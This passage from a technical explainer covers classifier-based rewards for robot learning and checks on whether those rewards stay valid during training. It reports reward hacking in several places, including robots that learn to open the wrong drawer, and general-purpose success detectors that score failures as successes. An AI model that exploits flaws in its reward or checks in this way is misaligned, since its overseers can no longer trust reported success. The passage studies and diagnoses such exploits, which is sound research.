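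Singh and colleagues use the answers in two ways. Plain RAQ adds each queried state to the classifier's training data, labelled 1 or 0 according to the answer. VICE-RAQ combines the questions with VICE's retrained classifier. It adds the state to the success examples if the person says yes, and discards the answer if the person says no, because the replay buffer already holds that state with label 0. A question that uncovers an exploit therefore changes nothing in VICE-RAQ, and the benefit must come from the extra success examples. Singh and colleagues did not test putting the rejected image in every batch, which would help when exploit states are so rare in the buffer that half of all batches contain none.

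On the real robot, each task started with 80 success examples. The percentages give the share of ten trials that succeeded.

| Task | Questions | Practice time | Frozen classifier | VICE | RAQ | VICE-RAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 hours | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 hours | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 hours | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

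In the mug task, at most 25 additional examples raised the number of successes from zero to ten in ten trials. Asking questions without retraining the classifier failed on the book task, and retraining without asking questions failed on the mug task. With only ten trials, a measured 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 31% to 83%, but the gaps between 0% and 100% are too large to be due to chance.

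In simulated experiments, Singh and colleagues gave each method only ten success examples and trained it five times on each of three tasks. In all five runs, VICE-RAQ learned to open a door on nearly every attempt, while RAQ and VICE each failed in some runs. When the task was to push a mug, VICE did as well as VICE-RAQ without using questions.

The questions covered less than half a percent of the states the robot visited, but they came every two to five minutes, so a person had to stay nearby for the whole session. Singh and colleagues consider about 50 questions per run a large number.

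The questions also change the density ratio, because each confirmed success becomes an example. Suppose 64 of the 80 examples show the high shelf and 16 show the low one, while the agent uses the shelves 20:80. The density ratio is then 16 times as large for the high shelf. The high shelf therefore scores higher, and all 25 questions are about it. If every answer is yes, 89 of the 105 examples show the high shelf, and the factor grows to 22. If the program had instead picked 25 of the agent's successes at random, 5 would show the high shelf and 20 the low one, and the factor would fall to 7.7. Asking about the highest score is a good way to find false positives, but it can strengthen an existing preference in the examples.

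The same rule tends to miss kinds of success that the examples lack. The middle shelf's score falls each time the agent uses it, so other states soon outrank it and the program never asks about it. Asking about some states at random would help with both problems and also provide an estimate of the class prior.

### Sorting the agent's episodes by outcome

Tsao and colleagues assume that something reports at the end of each episode whether the robot succeeded. Their method, success visitation matching, keeps successful and failed episodes in separate stores. A classifier learns to tell which store a state-action pair came from, and its odds estimate the ratio in this reward:

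r_h(s,a) = r_out(s) + λ × clip_β( log [w⁺_h(s,a) / w⁻_h(s,a)] ).

Here r_out is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. The densities w⁺_h and w⁻_h describe how common the pair is at time step h of successful and failed episodes, respectively. The weight λ scales the second term, and clip_β limits the logarithm to [−β, β]. The first term is nonzero only at the moment of success, whereas the second gives feedback at every step on whether the agent is doing what earlier successful attempts did.

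Both densities come from the agent, so the person's habits no longer matter. Let f be the share of stored episodes that succeeded after passing through the pair at step h, and σ the share of all stored episodes that succeeded. Bayes' rule then gives the formula for an ordinary case-control study:

w⁺_h/w⁻_h = [f/(1 − f)] × [(1 − σ)/σ].

The success rate σ still shifts the reward. A pair with f = 0.5 has a ratio of 9 if 10% of the stored episodes succeeded, but 1/9 if 90% did. However, the program can calculate σ exactly from the stored episodes and divide out its effect, which it can't do with the class prior of an ordinary success classifier.

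Tsao and colleagues prove that adding a second term to the reward can't make the agent prefer behaviour that doesn't complete the task, as long as the same action in the same state always has the same result. Under that assumption, any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the probability of success, for any positive λ and β and any collection of stored episodes. In the proof, they treat states and actions as countable and estimate the two densities by counting.

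Once success is out of reach, the agent receives the minimum reward, −λβ, at every remaining step, because no successful episode contains that state-action pair at that step. The action that put success out of reach also receives the minimum, since it can never have led to success. An agent that goes on to succeed receives at least this minimum at each step, plus 1 for the outcome. Succeeding therefore always yields more reward than failing. The theorem guarantees only that the agent succeeds before the time limit, not that it succeeds quickly.

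The result can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose a robot has always thrown objects onto the high shelf, where half of them stay, and has never tried placing one on the low shelf, where all of them would stay. Let λβ be 1. The throw occurs in every stored episode, successful or not, so its log-ratio is 0. The robot then earns 2 if the object stays (1 for the outcome and 1 from the second term) and −1 if it falls, so a throw is worth 0.5 on average. Placing an object on the low shelf earns −1 for an action that no stored success contains, then 1 for the outcome and −1 for another unfamiliar state. That adds up to −1, so the robot keeps throwing. The problem couldn't arise if every throw from the same state had the same outcome.

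The clip matters more in the proof than in practice. In the experiments on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for robot arms, λ was 0.05 and the clipping value, presumably β, was 20. A log-ratio of 20 is so large that the clip can rarely have had any effect. Tsao and colleagues report no experiment that varies the clipping value.

They tested the method mainly on robots that could already do a task some of the time:

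- In 16 LIBERO kitchen tasks, the starting policy succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts. The method raised the average above 80% in all three kitchens, and did so with two different learning algorithms. With one of them, it either needed at most half as much practice as the other rewards or ended with a much higher success rate.
- On three tasks from RoboCasa, another simulated kitchen, it quickly reached about 90%, while the other rewards led to no improvement.
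- With π0, a general robot-control model with 3.3 billion parameters, it reached 90% on four tasks in about half as many steps as training on the outcome alone. π0 had started between 10% and 30%.
- A real WidowX arm learned to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth, with success rates above 80% on each. Training on the outcome alone led to no improvement on the first two tasks.

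### How much do sorted failures help?

In a simulated task from the Robomimic benchmark, Tsao and colleagues slowed the agent's learning by adding successes to the set of failed episodes. If α is the share of successes in that set, the ratio becomes w⁺/(αw⁺ + (1 − α)w⁻). With α = 0.5, the log-ratio falls from 2.3 to 0.6 for a pair that is ten times as common in successes, and rises from −2.3 to −1.7 for a pair that is ten times as common in failures. The difference between the two pairs halves, from 4.6 to 2.3. In this example, most of the reduction comes from the lower reward for the better pair, although Tsao and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of negative feedback.

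GAIL's equally good result on the same benchmark, with 200 demonstrations and no outcome labels, seems to contradict this, because GAIL's negatives also include the agent's successes. But in the test with α, successes were among the negatives from the start, whereas the GAIL agent began with a success rate of 0%, so its negatives contained no successes at first. Tsao and colleagues also suggest that the tasks were simple enough for a handful of successful examples to define success. Sorting an agent's episodes by outcome may therefore add little when the agent starts with no successes and has good positive examples.

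Sorting should matter more when the agent already succeeds part of the time. Results on the kitchen tasks were better than with fixed positives, but they don't settle this, because the version with fixed positives also put every later success among the negatives. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences.

This countermeasure requires an outcome signal, which success examples were meant to replace. A simulator provides the signal automatically, but on the WidowX arm a person had to judge the attempts. If a flawed detector sorted them instead, a failed attempt that exploited the flaw would be stored as a success, and the classifier would learn to reward every step that led to it.

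The method also needs some initial successes. Tsao and colleagues ran the starting policy for 20 episodes on each LIBERO task before training. A policy with a 1% success rate has an 82% chance of failing all 20, which leaves the classifier with no positives at the start. In the Robomimic experiments, where the agent had no starting policy, the 200 demonstrations supplied the first positives.

### Limiting how sharply the output can change

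*Regularisation* adds a restriction that makes the classifier's output change more gradually, so that the agent's states don't all score close to 0.

A *gradient penalty* is a term added to the classifier's loss that depends on how steeply the output changes with the input. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* (2021) describes a common form, which pushes the slope towards 1. If the slope of the log-odds never exceeded 1, two states 0.5 apart could differ in log-odds by at most 0.5, so their estimated ratios would differ by a factor of at most 1.65, even if the true ratios differed by a factor of 1,000. The restriction makes the estimates change more gradually on the way to a success, but it also blurs small differences between states that decide whether the task is solved.

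The evidence for gradient penalties comes from imitation learning and is contradictory. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) tested versions of GAIL that learn from a replay buffer. The agent collected barely any reward without the penalty and performed nearly as well as the expert with it. The paper calls the penalty empirically necessary and sufficient in its setting. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) disputes an earlier finding of this kind. Its search over a very wide range of settings found agents that learned efficiently without any explicit regulariser in all the environments that the earlier study used. It therefore seems that the penalty can make training work, but that careful choice of the other settings can replace it.

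Both ways require tuning. *Imitation by Predicting Observations* (2021) found that a classifier given only observations needed regularisation on many tasks. The paper set the weight of the gradient penalty separately for each environment. To choose a weight, the programmer has to know which policy actually performs best. A simulator can provide this information, but someone who has only success examples must measure performance by hand.

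*Mixup* trains the classifier on blends of two images instead of single images. If m is a random number between 0 and 1, the blended image and its label are

s̃ = m s_i + (1 − m) s_j and ỹ = m y_i + (1 − m) y_j.

A blend of 70% open drawer from the examples and 30% closed drawer from the buffer has the label 0.7. The classifier's output therefore learns to change smoothly between the two labels, which gives the agent a gradually increasing reward to follow. However, the output for a state now also depends on which blends resemble that state, so the odds no longer estimate the density ratio exactly. Singh and colleagues found that mixup greatly improved performance on the simulated door and ball-picking tasks but slightly lowered it on the mug-pushing task.

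A smoother reward can also mislead the agent. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared classifiers in a simulated maze. A classifier trained until it fitted the data completely gave reward only at the goal. Adding *weight decay*, which keeps the network's weights small, and stopping training early made the reward smoother, but it no longer identified the goal accurately. In such a maze, a point just behind a wall may be close to the goal in a straight line but far away through the corridors. VICE's reward was higher at points closer to the goal in a straight line, and its agent got stuck.

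Averaging several classifiers can also reduce the errors that an agent exploits. *A GAN-Like Approach for Physics-Based Imitation Learning and Interactive Character Control* gives one network several final layers, each with its own random starting weights, because a single one is prone to overfitting. If one classifier overrates the best-looking of 1,000 equally good regions by 1.6 on average, averaging ten classifiers with independent errors reduces this to 0.5. Classifiers that train on the same examples share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller in practice.

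These restrictions address only the difference between a real network's output and the ideal density ratio, and don't correct for the person's habits or the rising class prior.

### Giving unfamiliar states an uncertain score

An ordinary classifier may give any output for a state that neither collection covers. Li and colleagues use *normalised maximum likelihood* to bring such outputs close to 0.5. The program adds the state to the training data with label 1, retrains the classifier and records the probability it gives to label 1. It then repeats the process with label 0, recording the probability of label 0. The output is the first probability divided by the sum of the two. If many similar states already have label 0, the retrained classifier still gives label 1 a low probability, so the output is low. If the training data contains no similar states, the classifier can fit either label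 equally well, and the output is 0.5.

The exact output is easy to calculate when every state has its own adjustable value, so that no state affects another. Suppose a state appears G times among the examples and N times among the agent's states. Adding one copy with label 1 gives that label a probability of (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). Adding one with label 0 gives that label (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). Dividing the first by the sum gives

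D(s) = (G + 1)/(N + G + 2).

The odds are (G + 1)/(N + 1) instead of G/N, so the method in effect adds one imaginary example and one imaginary visit to every state.

| State | Examples G | Visits N | Ordinary output | Output with the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken drawer, never seen | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0.50 |
| Broken drawer | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Broken drawer | 0 | 98 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Open drawer | 30 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
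| Open drawer | 30 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Open drawer | 30 | 270 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The output is 1/(N + 2) for states that are absent from the examples, which acts as a bonus for exploring states the agent has rarely visited. The last two rows show that the method does not change the agent-dependent denominator, so the reward for an open drawer still falls as the robot opens it more often.

Retraining a network twice for every state is far too slow. Li and colleagues measured 15 to 21 seconds per state, or four to six hours for each round of 1,000 steps. They therefore used meta-learning, which trains a network so that a single small update adapts it to an added state. Their method, MURAL, takes about 0.009 seconds per state. That is still about 20 times as long as an ordinary classifier, but a whole training round takes only 1.4 to 2 times as long as it would with one.

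MURAL outperformed VICE on seven simulated tasks: two mazes, three robot-arm tasks, a maze for a four-legged robot, and a task in which a robot hand had to move an object. Each task came with 150 success examples. MURAL also outperformed methods that reward exploration without regard to the task, and did about as well as or better than a hand-written reward based on distance to the goal.

An ablation suggests that exploration alone doesn't explain the result. Li and colleagues trained the uncertainty-aware classifier without success examples, so that it rewarded only novelty, and added its output to an ordinary classifier's reward. The agent did poorly with this combined reward. When they scrambled the coordinates of a maze so that neighbouring positions no longer looked alike, MURAL still solved it in most runs, while VICE did much worse. But MURAL did better in the original maze, so it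 benefits from both exploration and similarities between states.

Exploration can also help the agent find successes that the examples lack. In one maze, the agent started in the middle and all five examples were on the left, but some places on the right, closer to the start, were also rewarded. VICE went only left. MURAL went left at first but kept exploring, found the rewarded places on the right and then concentrated on them. However, the agent apparently received the true reward when it reached them. Without that signal, MURAL would explore the middle shelf once or twice and then lower the shelf's score with each visit, as VICE does.

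Li and colleagues tested MURAL only in simulation, with positions and joint angles as input instead of camera images. On a real robot, the bonus for unfamiliar states would also be a risk, because it could reward the robot for breaking things, such as pulling the front off a drawer.

The bonus may also last longer than the table suggests, because Li and colleagues draw about 1,000 of the agent's states for each update. If the buffer holds 100,000 states, 98 visits to the broken drawer contribute about one state to that sample, and the formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.01. With a large buffer, MURAL therefore corrects an exploit slowly, as ordinary retraining does.

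### Success detectors trained in advance

A pretrained success detector is a large model that judges images or video of an attempt, usually together with a written instruction. It doesn't train on the agent's states, so their density doesn't enter its score as a denominator. An open drawer gets the same score however often the robot opens it, and a fixed cut-off means the same thing throughout training. But the detector usually stays frozen while the agent learns, so if the agent finds a failure that scores highly, no new labels correct the score.

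*RoboReward* gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, scoring robots both too low and too high. The model gave 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open, and the full 5 to one that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down.

*SOLE-R1* compares how often a model judges the robot successful with how often the robot succeeds. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed mainly through reward hacking, with high judged success and low true success. SOLE-R1, a model trained specifically to reward robots, usually identified failure but sometimes gave rewards too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from. All the models sometimes missed brief events, misjudged partly hidden objects, and gave moderate scores when an object was merely close to its target.

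A stricter cut-off is the easiest correction to make. *VLAW* (2026) uses a fine-tuned model to classify an attempt as a success or failure from 16 frames. The model's yes-or-no answers accepted too many failures, so the method counts an attempt as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of failures accepted. However, the yes-or-no answers had already missed 7 of 22 real successes, and a stricter cut-off is unlikely to recover any of them. It also doesn't help with failures that the model scores as highly as successes.

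The drawer experiments in *CriticHack* show how large the effect of such errors can be. Before training, the robot opened the middle drawer, as instructed, in 17.2% of attempts and the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's true success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
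| Robometer with other objects put back | +14.1 | +1.9 |

Robometer gave successes a slightly higher average score (0.64) than attempts that opened the wrong drawer (0.61). The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures achieved very little. *CriticHack* explains the result with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. Such training multiplies the frequency of an attempt with score r by a factor proportional to e^(kr), where k grows as training gets stronger. With k = 2, and if every attempt received the average score for its outcome, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 23%. Both would replace low-scoring failures, so a failure can become more common even if the detector ranks it below a success.

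The last row of the table shows a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, the program copies the simulator's state, puts every object the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images, in which the wrong drawer hasn't moved. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block next to a similar cube. In one arrangement, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% with the ordinary score, but fell to zero with the re-rendered images, and success rose from 19% to 82%.

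The benefit carried over to a real robot arm. Policies trained in simulation with the ordinary score opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of 120 trials, compared with 10.8% for those trained with the re-rendered images. Their success rates were similar, at 17.5% and 18.3% respectively.

Re-rendering requires a simulator during training and a way to tell which objects the instruction names. A simpler rule, which gives no reward whenever another object moves, failed in the drawer task because successful attempts also nudge the other drawers. Re-rendering also targets only errors caused by changes to other objects. If Robometer overrates a middle drawer that is barely open, putting the other drawers back doesn't change the score.

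## How can one check the classifier during training?

Some useful checks follow from the definition of a density ratio. One can average the classifier's odds and score success examples that weren't used in training, with only the data that the loop already has. If a person has time, they can also label a random sample of the agent's states and inspect the highest-scoring states. These checks are better than watching the training loss or the reward, because the loss can fall even when the odds are no longer a density ratio, and the reward can rise without the robot succeeding more often.

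### The average odds should be 1

The programmer sets aside some of the agent's states before training the classifier, scores them and averages the odds. With balanced batches, an ideal classifier's odds are p₊(s)/q_k(s), so the average over the agent's states is

∫ q_k(s) × p₊(s)/q_k(s) ds = ∫ p₊(s) ds = 1,

because q_k cancels and a density adds up to 1. With one success example to nine agent states, the average should be 1/9. The test states must be held out because training pushes down the outputs on the agent's states that it uses.

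The cancellation works only where q_k is above zero, so the integral leaves out any example states the agent never reaches. If the agent has never opened the drawer, the average odds should be 0. If it reaches only the low shelf, and a fifth of the examples show that shelf, the average should be 0.2. An average below 1 can therefore be correct, but with balanced batches, an average above 1 always comes from an error in the classifier or in the sample.

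Sampling error can be large even when the classifier is perfect. Suppose every state is clearly a success or a failure, and the examples match the agent's successes. Each success then has odds of 1/η_k, and each failure has odds of 0. When η_k is 0.001, each success has odds of 1,000, so the average odds in a sample of 2,000 states are half the number of successes drawn. Such a sample contains two successes on average. If the states are independent, the average odds are 0 in 14% of samples, 0.5 in 27%, 1 in 27% and higher in 32%.

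| Class prior η_k | Odds of a success | Standard error with 2,000 states | States needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.71 | 99,900 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 9,900 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.07 | 900 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.03 | 150 |

Miller, Weniger and Forré (2022) met the same difficulty in *Contrastive Neural Ratio Estimation for Simulation-based Inference*. They train classifiers to estimate which settings of a simulator could have produced an observation, such as which planet mass fits a star's light curve. Their ratios should also average 1, but a performance measure containing such an average was so noisy that they based their conclusions on a different measure.

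A steadier check adds the classifier's average output over held-out examples to its average output over held-out agent states. The sum should be 1, because it equals ∫ (p₊ + q_k) D ds and the ideal D is p₊/(p₊ + q_k). Outputs can't exceed 1, so a few states can't dominate the result, and the check doesn't need the support condition. However, the sum hardly responds to errors in large ratios. If η_k is 0.001 and the classifier overestimates the ratio tenfold at every success, the sum rises from 1 to only 1.001.

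### Wrong classifiers that pass

A classifier that outputs 0.5 for every state has odds of 1 everywhere, so its average odds are 1 and it passes the check. *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026), which uses density ratios as statistical weights, gives this case as a reason why a correct average is not sufficient. Some methods pass automatically. For example, *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) rescales the estimated ratio to have an average of 1, after which the average can't be used to detect a wrong scale.

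*Causal Density Functions* (Mahadevan, 2026) describes a stricter test. The programmer chooses a property in advance, such as "the object is on the high shelf", and weights each held-out agent state by the classifier's odds for that state. The weighted share of states with the property should equal its share among held-out examples. Suppose the object is on the high shelf in 20% of the agent's states, where the odds are 4, and on the low shelf in the other 80%, where the odds are 0.25. The weighted share of the high shelf is then 0.2 × 4 = 80%, which matches the examples. The classifier that always outputs 0.5 fails the test because its odds are always 1, which leaves the share at 20%.

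A large gap is direct evidence against the ratio, but Mahadevan cautions that small gaps for a few properties don't show that the rest of the ratio is correct. He also recommends reporting the unweighted gap for comparison, though his own archived results omit it. One weighted average on simulated data was off by 2.0, and without the unweighted gap, readers can't tell whether the weights reduced or increased the error.

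A second classifier can test the ratio estimated by the first. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) proposes training it to separate one sample from the other after weighting by the estimated ratio. Here it would compare the success examples with the agent's states, with those states weighted by the first classifier's odds. The odds are wrong if it can tell them apart. A second classifier that is too weak could miss the difference, so Miller and colleagues also test whether it can separate the unweighted samples. In their experiment, two training methods both accurately estimated the simulator's settings, but one produced ratios containing an arbitrary factor, and only that method failed the test.

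With rare successes this test has the same problem as the average, since two of the 2,000 states carry nearly all the weight. It also doesn't reliably detect a classifier that uses lighting. If all the examples are bright and a tenth of the agent's images are, odds based on brightness alone still average 1. A second classifier that also uses the drawer would flag these odds, but it wouldn't flag odds that capture the differences in both lighting and the drawer.

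### Scoring success examples that training did not use

Success examples held out of training should score about as high as the training examples. If they score lower, the classifier has memorised its training examples, as the GAIL classifier did in Xu and Denil's lifting task. The gap is easier to see in log-odds than in the classifier's outputs. Outputs of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by only 0.009, but their log-odds are 6.9 and 4.6, which is a large difference in reward if the agent is rewarded with the log-odds.

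The programmer should hold out whole photo sessions instead of single photographs. Ten pictures of the same open drawer taken within a minute are near-duplicates, and a network that has memorised nine of them will probably recognise the tenth.

However, this check covers only the photographs that the person supplied. If every session took place in daylight, the held-out photographs are bright too, and a classifier that relies on brightness scores them highly. An outdated classifier gives the training and held-out photographs the same outdated score. Kinds of success that the person never photographed are missing from both sets.

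### Labelling a random sample of the agent's states

Eysenbach and colleagues' result that success examples and transitions can't determine the success probability means that some checks need outside information. A small audit can supply it:

1. The program draws 200 states at random from the pool that provides the classifier's label-0 data and leaves them out of training.
2. A person marks each one as a success or a failure without seeing its score.
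3. The share of successes gives an estimate of η_k.
4. The programmer compares the scores of the confirmed successes with the ceiling, 1/(1 + η_k).

Suppose 80 of the 200 are successes, so the estimate is 0.4. Confirmed successes should then score 1/1.4, or about 0.71, which is odds of 2.5. Sampling error in the estimate changes the expected score only slightly, to between about 0.68 and 0.75.

A correct classifier may score some successes higher than others. If the agent's successes divide 20:80 between the high and low shelves and the examples divide 80:20, the correct scores are 0.91 for the high shelf and 0.38 for the low shelf, and the agent's successes average only 0.49. Their average *odds* are still 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 2.5. This average equals 1/η_k for any mixture, provided that all the examples are clear successes and the agent reaches every kind they show. The average odds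 of confirmed successes are therefore worth comparing with 1/η_k first. Sorting the scores by kind of success then shows which kinds receive too little reward.

A random sample can easily miss a rare exploit. If an exploit makes up 0.5% of the agent's states, a sample of 200 states has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### Inspecting the highest scores

A person can look at the 16 recent states that the classifier scores highest, taking at most one from each episode so that they don't all show the same moment. The agent learns from high scores, so a rare exploit should rank near the top even if a random sample misses it.

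In its drawer experiments, *CriticHack* collected 20,992 attempts from policies before and during training. The policy had opened the wrong drawer in 13 of the 16 attempts that the reward model Robometer scored highest, and in 156 of the top 256. A small classifier trained on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator had only successes in its top 16.

The usual summary statistic, AUROC, did not reveal the problem. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Robometer's AUROC was 0.81 over all these attempts, but 0.37, worse than chance, when successes were compared only with attempts that opened the wrong drawer. Failures that achieved little were much more common and easy to recognise, so they kept the overall figure high.

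Inspecting only the highest-scoring attempts misses errors that rank just below real successes, and these can still become more common during training. *CriticHack* therefore adds a check before training. Someone labels 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy and sorts the failures by kind. The check raises a warning if attempts on the wrong object score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, which are all attempts in the drawer task and the correct stacks in the stacking task. The check's prediction held in all nine studies, and in seven of them the researchers made it before training. The check needs far fewer labels than supervising a training run, one of which had 5,040 attempts. If the classifier is retrained, its scores change every round, so the comparison would need repeating.

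### When the audited successes score 0.97 or 0.05

Suppose the audit finds a success share of 0.4, but confirmed successes score 0.97 instead of 0.71. Their odds are 0.97/0.03, or about 32, so they contribute 0.4 × 32 ≈ 13 to the average odds. Failures can't lower this because odds are never negative. A density ratio can't average 13 over the agent's states, so the classifier's odds are not a density ratio for the current data.

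The classifier is probably stale. A score of 0.97 would be right if 3% of the agent's states were successes, which may have been the share when the classifier last trained properly. The programmer can test this by pausing the policy and training a copy of the classifier on current states. If staleness is the cause, the score should fall towards 0.71.

Three other explanations are quick to rule out. The batches may contain about 13 success examples for every agent state, which multiplies all odds by 13. The audit may have used the newest episodes while the classifier trains on a replay buffer with only 3% successes, in which case 0.97 is correct for the buffer. Or the classifier may use a PU loss, which is meant to produce an output near 1 for a clear success.

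Now suppose the confirmed successes score 0.05 and held-out examples score 0.98. Memorisation can't explain the gap, because the classifier wasn't trained on the held-out examples. If the agent's failures also score 0.05 or less, the average odds are at most 0.053. If the ratio were accurate, only about 5% of the examples would resemble anything the agent produces, even though it succeeds in 40% of its states.

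Either the classifier is separating the person's images from the robot's by something like lighting, or the examples show a different kind of success. Two sets of new photographs can help to decide which. For the first set, the person reproduces the robot's result, say an object on the middle shelf, with the camera and lighting used for the examples. A high score suggests that lighting or another difference between the sources is the problem, and the remedy is to add examples taken under the robot's conditions. For the second set, the person places an object on the high shelf, as in the examples, but under the robot's conditions. A high score here suggests that the examples lack the robot's kind of success, and the remedy is to add examples of the middle shelf. If both sets score low, both problems may be present.

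### Why high accuracy can be a bad sign

Accuracy measures how often the classifier correctly guesses whether a state came from the success examples or the agent, not how often it correctly identifies success. The table compares four classifiers when 40% of the agent's states are successes and the held-out states are split evenly between the two sources. It assumes that every state is clearly a success or a failure and, in every row but the third, that the examples match the agent's successes.

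| Classifier | Average odds | Held-out examples | Confirmed successes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current density ratio | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Stale | 13 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Separates the sources | 0.05 or less | 0.98 | 0.05 | Nearly 1 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The classifier that penalises the agent for succeeding has the highest accuracy. The stale classifier has the same accuracy as the current one, because 0.71 and 0.97 are both above 0.5.

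As the agent's states come to resemble the examples, even an ideal classifier's accuracy should fall towards 0.5. Miller and colleagues use a classifier to compare an estimated distribution with the true one, where an accuracy of 0.5 is the best result. They point out that the same accuracy can also mean the classifier lacks the capacity to find a difference. In the drawer task, the programmer can check for this by testing the classifier on the examples and an untrained policy's states, which a working classifier should still separate easily.

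Near-perfect accuracy is normal when successes are rare. At η_k = 0.001, the ideal accuracy is 0.9995. But accuracy this high also means that the two collections hardly overlap, which makes the estimated ratio unreliable. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends plotting a histogram of the log-ratios for each collection. When there is little overlap, the log-ratios become extreme in either direction. Where the histograms overlap, the programmer can check the classifier's calibration. For example, 71% of the held-out states that score 0.71 should be success examples.

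### Evaluations of robot success detectors

*No Free Checker* finds that researchers validate such detectors in three ways: they measure the detector's agreement with human labels on a fixed set of attempts, the performance of a policy trained on it, and the detector's behaviour under reward hacking. Most of the large datasets are for measuring agreement with human labels.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 detectors on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so a detector can't score well by always guessing the more common outcome. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. On assembly tasks where success depends on physical contact, no model exceeded 0.60. The models also tended to predict success when the evidence was ambiguous, an error that an agent can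 exploit.

The five detectors built to recognise robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Earlier evaluations had mostly tested each detector on the source used to develop it. The results suggest that a good score on held-out data from one source is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on another, and a success classifier always works with data from two sources. Human labels also need checking. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of their attempts by hand and replaced any that had a wrong or ambiguous label.

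A single accuracy figure also doesn't show whether a classifier mistakes failures for successes or successes for failures. *Robometer* (2026) compares detectors separately on successful, suboptimal and failed attempts. GPT-5-mini classified many of the failed and suboptimal attempts as successes, while another model, VLAC, often classified successful attempts as failures.

Labelled real-robot failures are becoming easier to obtain. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) provides 3,718 episodes on 12 tasks: 600 demonstrations and 3,118 labelled attempts by seven policies. All the policies for a task learned from the same 50 demonstrations. Recordings of successful attempts stop at completion, while failures run until the operator ends them, so a detector that receives whole videos could tell them apart by length. Ending the successful recordings at completion also lowers the class prior.

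The number of labels a check needs depends on its purpose. *E-valuator* (2025) estimates a density ratio between the scores of an AI agent's successful and unsuccessful attempts, and takes the share of each outcome from a labelled calibration set. In its experiments, a few hundred labelled attempts were enough to keep false alarms at the chosen rate. As with conformal failure detectors, this result holds only while the policy stays fixed. Training changes the policy, so labels from round 10 can't establish the false-alarm rate in round 50.
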